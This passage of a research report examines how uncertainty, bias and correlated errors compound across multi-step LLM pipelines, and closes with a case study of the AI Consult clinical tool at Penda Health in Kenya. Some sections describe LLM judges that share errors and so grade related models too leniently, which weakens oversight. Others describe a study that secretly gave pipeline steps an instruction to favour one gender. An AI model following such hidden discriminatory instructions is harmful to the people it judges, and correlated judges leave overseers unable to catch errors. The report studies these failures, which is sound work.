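All these methods depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates they start with. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that audited 88 system prompts) reviewed 120 papers on the subject and tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

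When the researchers checked calibration separately at different points in a run, they also found late overconfidence that the average over all stages had hidden. Training may be part of the cause. An earlier study they cite found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human feedback can make stated confidence less reliable and push it upwards. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model's stated confidence in its last step scored 0.428 on medical questions, so it tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

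Word probabilities did better in many of those tests, but some commercial services return only text. The probabilities also mix doubt about wording with doubt about meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability among them. No figure taken from the model alone can reveal a fault in the material it received. At the clinic, a medication list from three years ago would look as certain as one from yesterday unless the software passed on the date.

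Even if every step is perfectly calibrated, the chain's reliability also depends on whether the steps fail on the same cases, as it did for the clinic's error rates. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time and correctly report a confidence of 0.5. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the pair may succeed half the time or never, depending on how much their failures overlap.

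Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives too high a figure when the steps are overconfident, and too low a figure when they tend to succeed or fail together. On short chains of questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence mattered more, so the multiplied figure overstated reliability. On long simulated household tasks, the steps were substantially dependent on each other, and multiplying their actual success rates gave too low a figure. The clinic's chain is short, which suggests that overconfidence would be its bigger problem, though only its own data could confirm that.

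A step can also pass on a set of answers instead of a score. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to choose a set that will contain the right answer at a fixed rate, say 95%. For the clinic's patient, the set might contain both A and B. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, acts when its set contains a single action and asks for help when it contains several. However, the guarantee weakens along a chain because misses at different steps can add up, like the clinic's errors. It also assumes that new cases resemble the past ones, which is harder to defend when each step depends on earlier ones. Newer methods set the thresholds for all the steps jointly.

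Lin and colleagues found almost no work on uncertainty in agents before 2024 and rapid growth since. They found no public collection of runs from several fields on which to compare these methods under the same rules, so an operator choosing between them has to rely mostly on tests that each method's inventors designed.

### Deciding what to do about the doubt

Xia and colleagues observe that one system uses a signal to filter answers, another to pick a stronger model and a third to decline to answer, usually without explaining why the signal justifies that use. Even a good risk score is not enough to justify a use, because equally likely mistakes may not be equally easy to undo. Sending an email to the wrong person, for example, is harder to undo than opening the wrong file.

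Lin and colleagues therefore favour a different quantity, the intervention advantage:

advantage of an action = expected value if the system takes it − expected value if the system carries on

The clinic's patient with a 0.62 probability of needing urgent care shows why this can matter more than the probability. The service can put her on the list for a call at once, or first send a question that would settle whether she has A or B. Suppose that missing an urgent case is twice as bad as making an unnecessary call, which counts as a cost of 1. Calling at once has an expected cost of 0.38, the chance that the call is unnecessary. With the question, the clinic would call if she has A (expected cost 0.1) and not if she has B (0.2 × 2 = 0.4), for an average of

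(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.22

The question is worth asking as long as the trouble and delay add less than 0.16 to the expected loss. If missing an urgent case were ten times as bad and the probability were still 0.62, the expected loss under B would be 2 for not calling and only 0.8 for calling. The clinic should then call whichever condition she has, and the question would only waste time.

The right way to resolve a doubt also depends on its source. If the patient's message is ambiguous, the service should ask her what she meant, because searching medical references won't help. If the model lacks a fact about a drug, it should look the fact up, because the patient probably doesn't know it either. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases or show how long there is to act. A doubt about the tablets is easy to resolve before the reply goes out, by asking another question or passing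 the message to a nurse, but resolving it is much less useful once the patient has read that she should rest.

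## How small biases add up along a chain

A chain can be slightly wrong about every case without any single answer looking doubtful. Suppose each of the invented clinic's four steps makes messages sound a little less urgent, by 0.1 points on the scale from 1 to 5. If each step keeps the shift it inherits and adds its own, the final rating is 0.4 points too low. Suppose instead that each step makes a random error, equally likely to go up or down, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size) of 0.1. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of only 0.2. For k steps,

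total bias = k × b

standard deviation of the total random error = √k × σ

where b is each step's shift and σ is the standard deviation of each step's random error. With 16 steps, the bias would reach 1.6 points and the random error only 0.4.

Both formulas are idealised. If all four steps tend to err in the same direction on the same message, their random errors stop cancelling, and the standard deviation can rise to 0.4. Bias grows more slowly if later steps correct some of it. If each step halves the shift it inherits before adding its own 0.1, the totals after the four steps are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and the total stays below 0.2 however long the chain is.

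### Small shifts near a cut-off

Suppose the clinic's rating step calculates a score with decimals and rounds it, so the cut-off for a same-day call is effectively 3.5 rather than 4. In a typical week, 100 patients score at least 3.5, with 12 in each of the first four tenths of a point above that cut-off. If scores shift down by 0.1, 12 patients miss their call, and if they shift down by 0.4, 48 do. A reviewer might overlook a drop of 0.4 in the average rating, even though it removes almost half of the clinic's same-day calls.

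The shift makes no difference to a patient who scores 4.8. Random errors also change decisions near the cutoff, but they raise some patients' scores and lower others', so the total number of calls changes much less.

An operator who tests only clear-cut cases could therefore miss the bias completely. The position of the cut-off in the chain also matters, because later steps never receive the messages that an early step discards and so cannot correct its mistakes.

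### Passing several steps in a row

When people have to pass every step, small differences in pass rates multiply. If one group passes each step at 95% of another group's rate, its overall pass rate is about 81% of the other group's after four steps (0.95⁴) and about 77% after five (0.95⁵).

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups enter a four-step chain, and each step passes 80% of the first group and 76% of the second. About 205 people from the first group get through all four steps, compared with 167 from the second. In a test of this size, the four-percentage-point gap at the first step could easily be chance. The final gap of almost eight points would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

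A chain may also have more judging steps than its operator thinks. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies in which language models evaluate medical text. They point out that safety filters, search rankings and software that routes questions to different models also judge content, even if nobody calls them judges. None of the 49 studies had checked such components.

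### Fair steps in an unfair chain

Two groups can end up with different results even if every step, tested alone, passes them at the same rate. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) give a small example in *Fairness Under Composition*. Everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of passing a test. Half of group A is highly qualified and always passes, while the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups pass at an average rate of 75%, so the test is fair by that measure.

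Now everyone takes the test twice, with independent results:

| Rule | Highly qualified half of A | Less qualified half of A | Group A overall | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Pass both tests | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Pass at least one | 100% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |

Dwork and Ilvento work out the last row, and the row above it follows from the same numbers. Group A does better if people must pass both tests, and group B does better if one pass is enough. The test is the same in both cases. The results differ because the chance of passing varies from person to person within group A, which the average doesn't show.

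Checking the second test only on people who had passed the first would also be misleading, because the second test would look biased although it is identical to the first. Highly qualified people make up two-thirds of the group A members who passed the first test, so group A's pass rate on the second is 83%, against 75% for group B. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot safely show whether a system is fair, since unfair components can also combine into a fair system.

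*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) identifies conditions under which fairness does carry over from one stage to the next. It considers only people who deserve to succeed at the end, such as applicants who would do a job well. If the minority's pass rate among these people is x times the majority's at the first stage and y times at the second, the overall ratio is x × y.

In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the company interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants. If it then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, the two biases cancel, and the expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, the same 9-to-1 ratio as in the original pool.

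This calculation works only if the first stage judges people by the quality that matters at the end. Bower and colleagues describe an applicant who would do the job well but has a poor résumé because nobody taught them to write one. The first stage can treat equally good résumés equally and still reject too many such people. Similarly, the clinic's extraction step might treat equally clear messages equally but still put patients who write in a second language at a disadvantage, because they may describe an emergency less clearly. A later stage often cannot correct this, because it can only choose among the people who are left.

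Unfairness can also build up when a step compares people with one another. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, imagine a company that selects teams fairly and later promotes the best performer on each team. Intending to help, the company always puts minority employees on a team with a more experienced mentor from the majority. Minority employees are then as likely as anyone to join a team but much less likely to be promoted. With such comparisons, two stages that are each fair can produce an arbitrarily unfair result, and a simple audit of each stage would not detect it. A rating step that picks the most urgent message in each batch would carry the same risk, since a patient's chance of being picked would depend on who else was in the batch.

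### Why steps in one product lean the same way

Biases in opposite directions cancel, as in the hiring example, so the simple sum applies only if the steps are biased in the same direction. This is likely within one product because operators often use one model for every call, so each step has the same tendencies from training. They may also put the same system prompt in front of every step. If the clinic's prompt includes "avoid alarming patients", the instruction could soften the list of facts, then the summary, then the rating and finally the reply, though the operator probably had only the reply in mind.

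Adding a model as a judge may not help if it has the same weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than uniform guessing would predict:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from uniform guessing |
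|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported the same pattern for more capable models.

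Uniform guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two good models appear to share an error. The finding about judges matters more for chains. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the judge's were marked correct.

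In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a better baseline and newer models, comparing judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with human raters on tasks such as scoring essays and chatbot replies. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On six of seven sets of ratings, all four judges scored lower than the humans on average. For the essays, human raters gave 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, while no judge gave more than 4.2%. Averaging the four judges' scores would not remove this bias, because they are all too harsh.

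The three language models also repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from how often they usually give the same wrong answers on similar items. The median verdict of several judges was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

Human disagreement may explain some of this, since most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Some models also differ more than others. A second model of Jev's type, from Perplexity, scored lower than the humans on only four of the seven sets. A judge from another company is therefore worth trying, but an operator has to measure whether it errs on different cases.

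Using related models can also distort tests for bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that if the same model family writes and scores the test candidates, its preference for its own style gets mixed up with the bias being tested.

### Correlated judges in the MedJUDGE framework

The problem is especially relevant to medicine, where one family of models does much of the judging. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 36 of the 49 studies used GPT models as judges, 27 of them exclusively. Only one study assessed demographic bias. The review calls it "shared ignorance" when a judge approves an error because both it and the model that made the error lack the relevant knowledge.

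MedJUDGE, the framework they propose, includes formulas for estimating the effect. Suppose three judges each make a mistake on 15% of discharge summaries, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6.1%

(The paper gives 5.7%, which leaves out the last term.) With a correlation r between the judges' mistakes, the estimate becomes

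6.1% + r × (15% − 6.1%)

At r = 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, so using three judges instead of one removes only about a quarter of the errors, at three times the cost. At r = 1, three judges are no more accurate than one.

Correlation has the opposite effect when the judges check different things in sequence and any mistake counts. Suppose one judge checks the facts, another the medication and a third the clarity of the writing, and each is wrong about 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, 39% of summaries get at least one mistaken verdict. Li, Akhtar and colleagues write that correlation increases this share, but their formula lowers it to about 19% at r = 0.6. A decrease is correct, because mistakes that occur together affect fewer summaries. But the formula fails when the correlation is very strong. At r = 1 it gives 6%, which is impossible because the share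 can't be lower than a single judge's error rate.

MedJUDGE recommends at most three judging stages in a row. It limits the total error rate to 30% for low-risk uses such as research, 10% for moderate-risk uses such as checking clinical notes, and 5% for high-risk uses such as triage. The three-judge vote meets the 10% limit only if the assumed correlation, r, is below about 0.44.

The value of 0.6 has little support. It comes from Kim and colleagues' finding that two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. That is different from the correlation between their mistakes, which depends on how often both models are wrong on the same case. Li, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are based on assumed correlations and need checking on real clinical tasks. The formulas help show what to measure, but they cannot be used to certify a product.

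### Bias measured at each step

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), Li, Gao and Wang followed bias through chains of four steps. They used 70 scenarios, such as a transplant or a visa application, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Every step divided 100% of its preference among the candidates and explained its choice, and later steps read those explanations. The measure of bias was the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. With three candidates, the version in their worked example simplifies to

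G = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability)

so an even split scores 0. In chains of four identical steps, the average rose for seven of eight models. For DeepSeek-V3, it went from 0.133 to 0.186, which means that the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities widened from 20 to 28 percentage points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 0.149 to 0.119.

Another chain gave each step its own role. Results for four of the eight models show how much a review step's effect can vary:

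| Model | First judgement | Analysis | Review | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.116 | 0.147 | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.271 | 0.356 | 0.261 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.203 | 0.259 |

The review step lowered the score in six of the eight models, though the drop was negligible in one. The summary step then raised it again in all eight. Putting the review step last might therefore help more than putting it before a summary, but the experiment did not test that order.

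Most of the increase came early. In longer chains, made by repeating a block of several steps, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.067 to 0.133 after one block and only to 0.160 after four. This looks more like a total that levels off than one that grows by the same amount with each block.

The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of bias, because the Gini coefficient rises whenever a model becomes more certain, for whatever reason. In one transplant scenario, for example, the candidates are 50, 80 and 90, so a growing preference for the youngest may reflect life expectancy. The prompts also told the models to consider age, race and gender, which a careful operator would not do. One DeepSeek-V3 chain did favor younger, female and Black candidates in a separate count of its final choices, but the step-by-step scores do not show whether that preference grew.

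In a visa scenario, Li, Gao and Wang also added a sentence stating that young people often achieve innovations. They call it neutral, although it gives a reason to prefer younger candidates. It raised the youngest candidate's share at the first step from 40% to 60%, and the next three steps raised that share only to 70%, so most of the shift came from the sentence.

Other studies suggest that chains do not always amplify bias. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) simulated 20 multi-model systems on income and credit data. Some systems were more biased than the models they contained and some were less, and the models' individual scores did not predict which. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) studied a hiring process that retrieves résumés and then summarises them, drawing on interviews with companies that use such software. It measured fairness separately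 at each step, so it does not show how much bias summarising adds to the bias from retrieval.

### Biased prompts in longer chains

The most direct test of a biased prompt in a chain comes from Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. Five models predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. The researchers secretly told one or more steps to favour one gender in borderline cases, then measured

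shift = fall in predicted failures for the favoured group + rise in predicted failures for the other group

relative to the same chain without the instruction. If predicted failures fell by 5 percentage points for female students and rose by 2 points for male students, the shift would be 0.07.

The longest chain had three model steps. One explained patterns in the data, one made a prediction, and a judge settled any disagreement between that prediction and a conventional statistical model. On the mathematics course, the instruction to favour female students had these effects:

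| Model | Sum of the shifts when one step at a time had the instruction | Shift when all three had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The combined shift exceeded the sum of the individual shifts in only two of the five models, although Wu and colleagues emphasise the Gemini result and report similar patterns in the other models. The margins of error are too wide to be confident about GPT-5.4.

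The design of the chain probably explains why Gemini's shift nearly doubled. The judge decided only the cases on which the two predictions disagreed, so giving the instruction to the judge alone had almost no effect. A biased prediction step created more disagreements, which a biased judge could then settle in favour of female students. A judge without the instruction could reject the biased predictions, and the statistical model also helped reduce the shift. When only the prediction step had the instruction, the average shift was 74% smaller than in a chain with no statistical model or judge.

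A longer chain did not consistently make the bias worse. Wu and colleagues also tested a biased prediction step on its own and then after an explanation step that had no biased instruction. Adding the explanation step reduced the shift for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, but increased it for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. For Claude it fell from 0.171 to 0.076, and for Gemini it rose from 0.387 to 0.476.

There is therefore very little direct evidence that a longer chain amplifies the bias of an ordinary prompt. Wu and colleagues tested an instruction designed to discriminate, using one kind of prediction and chains of at most three model steps. Li, Gao and Wang tested longer chains but did not compare prompts with and without a biased instruction. A better experiment would run the same task with one, two and four steps, adding a well-meant line such as "avoid alarming patients" to one step or to all of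 them. Comparing each version with an otherwise identical chain without the line would show whether the line's effect adds up, levels off or fades.

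## AI Consult, a clinical decision-support tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. AI Consult checks clinical officers' notes for mistakes while they work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the tool's full system prompts and a study of its effects, and a randomized trial followed in 2026. Few other products in daily use have both their prompts and their results published.

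Penda had already tried two simpler designs. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into the medical record. Together with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to national guidelines from about 40% to over 90%, but they covered only a narrow range of problems. In February 2024 Penda added a button that clinicians could click to get feedback from a language model. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The version introduced in January 2025 therefore runs automatically.

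### One visit

When a clinician fills in a key field of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can continue without changing anything.

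A visit has five such checkpoints, each with its own system prompt:

| The clinician has just entered | The model reads |
|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Those, plus age and gender |
| History and examination | All of the above, plus the clinical notes |
| Tests | All of the above, plus tests and results |
| Diagnosis | All of the above, plus the diagnosis |
| Treatment | All of the above, plus medicines and referrals |

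Each call starts a new conversation, and its input does not include earlier alerts. AI Consult is therefore a chain in which the output of one call can reach the next only if the clinician changes the record because of it.

In one visit that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a two-and-a-half-year-old child had vomited four times. A blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, and a test for streptococcus was negative. The clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The model returned red because the diagnosis did not mention the anaemia indicated by the blood results, and it suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

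This alert follows closely from the wording of Penda's diagnosis prompt, which describes a patient with a cough whose blood test also shows anaemia, and instructs the model to return red until the clinician lists the anaemia. The alert did not mention the throat, and the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record even though a negative streptococcus test casts some doubt on it. One case can't show that the emphasis on anaemia drew attention away from the throat, but this side effect is worth checking for when a prompt singles out one kind of oversight.

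The rule also made less difference overall than this visit suggests. Physicians who later rated a sample of visits found that a relevant additional diagnosis was missing in 26.7% of visits without the tool and 27.0% with it. That category includes diagnoses other than anaemia, so the rule may still have worked for anaemia.

### What Penda wrote

Much of the text adapts a general model to a Nairobi clinic. The treatment prompt lists nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as first choices for urinary infections in Kenya, and ranks another common antibiotic lower because of its role in tuberculosis care. It also specifies that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, since the name sounds like a cephalosporin antibiotic. The test prompt instructs the model not to return red when a clinician leaves out a test that only a larger hospital could do. The diagnosis prompt instructs it to pay attention to local disease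 patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". All of these instructions shift the answers relative to GPT-4o's defaults, and patients seem unlikely to object to them.

The prompts are not entirely consistent, however. The vital-signs prompt assigns yellow to a breathing complaint with no oxygen reading or breathing rate, but further down, the same omission "triggers Red". Red is also the rating in a worked example in which a four-year-old with a cough has an oxygen reading but no breathing rate. Two of the three passages call for red, but only a test would show how often the model follows them.

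### Setting the threshold for an alert

Each prompt describes the three levels in words, without a numeric cutoff, and then gives sample cases with the expected reply. Penda can therefore move the threshold between colours by rewriting a definition or changing a sample case. Korom and colleagues call this "primarily a prompt engineering problem".

Penda adjusted the threshold for red alerts in both directions. It added examples so that missing vital signs would produce a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. In the published prompt, a record with no vital signs is red, but one with a few gaps is usually yellow. For the patient's history, early versions returned red too often. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but acting on every alert would have changed note-taking at Penda too drastically. The prompt now includes an instruction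 not to return red over "missing tangential information", such as the sexual history of someone with a mild sore throat.

Some unwanted alerts came from how the software triggered the model, not from the prompt's wording. A clinician might be halfway through the clinical notes when a red alert arrived about an earlier field. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the click as a sign that the notes were finished and sent them to the model. Half-written notes are likely to look incomplete, so another red alert could appear, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers fixed this by not counting acknowledgements as triggers. A more lenient prompt would have hidden the problem and weakened the alerts on finished notes.

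Whether the relaxed rule on histories is a bias depends on the reference. It is one relative to a textbook history, and Penda intended it. The rationale is that clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore all of them, including the serious ones. One objection is that the tool is supposed to improve local practice, so adjusting the threshold to that practice removes part of its purpose. The physicians who rated the notes offer an outside reference. They found key details of the history missing in 69.1% of visits without the tool and 58.9% with it, so most histories still fell short of their standard.

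A more useful test is who would be harmed by a missing alert. Almost nobody is worse off if the model overlooks the sexual history of a patient with a sore throat. But one of the prompt's examples is a 30-year-old woman with three days of lower abdominal pain and no menstrual history in the notes, and the expected reply is yellow. Such pain can be an early sign of ectopic pregnancy, which Penda lists among the conditions that may call for a follow-up the next day. The prompt makes an exception to its lenient rule for possible pregnancy, but the example works against that exception, and any harm would fall only on women. The relaxed threshold therefore seems a potential bias here, though it seems fitting for the sore throat.

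A yellow alert can lead to an important diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert, which she could have ignored, prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

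Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour at each checkpoint with the physicians' ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found a meaningful error:

| Part of the visit | Final colour green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

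For history, diagnosis and treatment, physicians found errors more often in visits that ended with a more serious colour. For tests, the colours had no visible relation to the physicians' judgement, though few visits ended in red for tests. Physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a green does not mean the treatment was free of errors. Some of the mismatch comes from the physicians, who agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors.

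### The 2025 study

The study gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

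In the main period, from March 1 to April 18, 2025, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

The researchers then gave the same rating form to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows the reduction in errors according to each rater. The figures in brackets come from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

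| Errors in | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (25.3%) | 46.5% (39.3%) | 46.4% (40.5%) |
| Tests | 10.3% (9.8%) | 9.9% (4.5%) | 13.7% (12.6%) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (16.8%) | 19.4% (18.1%) | 16.4% (14.7%) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (12.2%) | 21.5% (12.8%) | 19.1% (11.7%) |

Before adjustment, the models' grades showed larger gains than the physicians' in seven of eight comparisons. Korom and colleagues suggest this may reflect Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and two others then graded the notes. Models also tend to make the same errors, as the research on correlated judges found.

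After adjustment, the models' extra gain for treatment nearly disappears, although a second method of adjustment preserved most of it. The extra gain for history remains large under every method. Goodhart's law should have the most effect on history, because a clinician can improve a written history simply by writing more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without.

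Penda's management probably added to the effect. It measured uptake mainly by the share of visits in which a checkpoint's last colour was red, and it told each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. With coaching, the rate fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the shadow-mode group stayed at about 40%. A clinician can lower this rate by treating patients better or by recording more of what they already do. The physicians saw only the written record, so they could not always tell which had happened.

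Better notes do not explain the whole difference, though, because clinicians' prescribing decisions also changed with the tool. Physicians judged that clinicians had prescribed an inappropriate medicine in 59.4% of visits without the tool and 52.3% with it.

The people who ran the study had an interest in the result. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and chose the physicians who did the ratings. Hiding the groups from these physicians protects their ratings from deliberate favour, but not the choice of what to measure. The outcome closest to patients' interests was whether they felt better afterwards. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

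### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in all 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition.

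Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. In these raw counts, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the tool, an odds ratio of about 1.08. But the main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The two figures point in opposite directions because the raw figure pools all patients in each arm, while the adjusted figure comes from a model that estimates the tool's effect after accounting for differences in failure rates between clinics and between clinicians. The difference matters because the trial randomized clinicians, not patients, and patient numbers in the two arms ended up very uneven within clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the tool arm and 401 in the control arm. Pipeline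 had 90 in the tool arm and 585 in the control arm.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 15 of 500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 28 of 1,500 (1.9%) | 25 of 1,500 (1.7%) |

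The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in the trial, but readers can't check this directly because the paper gives odds ratios for each clinic instead of counts. Differences between clinicians may matter just as much. One busy officer with many failures can raise the raw rate for a whole arm, while the model adjusts for part of that officer's excess.

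The adjusted figure is the better guide, and the trial used the same type of model as its standard method throughout. But the figure's interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that the tool helped. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. This is easy to misread because the tool arm had slightly more failures.

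Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has few failures, and every clinic had few.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

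The written records improved with the tool. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear change in several decisions it measured separately. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the tool arm and 79% in the control arm received antibiotics, and treatment was correct for 42% and 46%, respectively. These groups were small, so the tool may still have had some effect. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the 4 cents the model cost.

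The software also let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, which could improve the quality of a note without changing the patient's care. The next model call then treats the copied text as the clinician's own findings, since nothing in the notes shows that it came from the model.

This trial was more independent than the 2025 study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or writing. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, and two of the researchers, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

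### From a red alert to a decision

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, examining both the model's advice and the clinician's response. It judged 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate or mostly so, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of them fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

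That last figure might suggest that clinicians were obeying bad advice. The counts in the paper's flow chart point to the opposite problem:

| The clinician followed the advice | Alerts | Decisions the panel judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel usually agreed with the model and objected when clinicians departed from it. It found only 15 cases in which a clinician was unjustified in fully following an alert. If the panel counted following unsafe advice as unjustified, clinicians fully followed at most 15 of the 42 unsafe alerts. They may also have acted on some of the bad advice in the others.

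In this chain, the clinician more often failed to act on a useful correction than caught an error by the model, although operators often describe the clinician's final decision as a safeguard against such errors. The repair rate in the earlier formula depends on how often the model detects a mistake and how often the clinician then acts, and a better model improves only the first.

The clinicians may have been wrong less often than the panel thought. They had seen the patients, while the panel worked from records. One clinician complained in the 2025 survey that the tool returned red for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician may also have explained the treatment to the patient, or sent them to the pharmacy, before the alert appeared. And reviewers who have just approved the tool's advice may be inclined to fault a clinician who ignored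 it.

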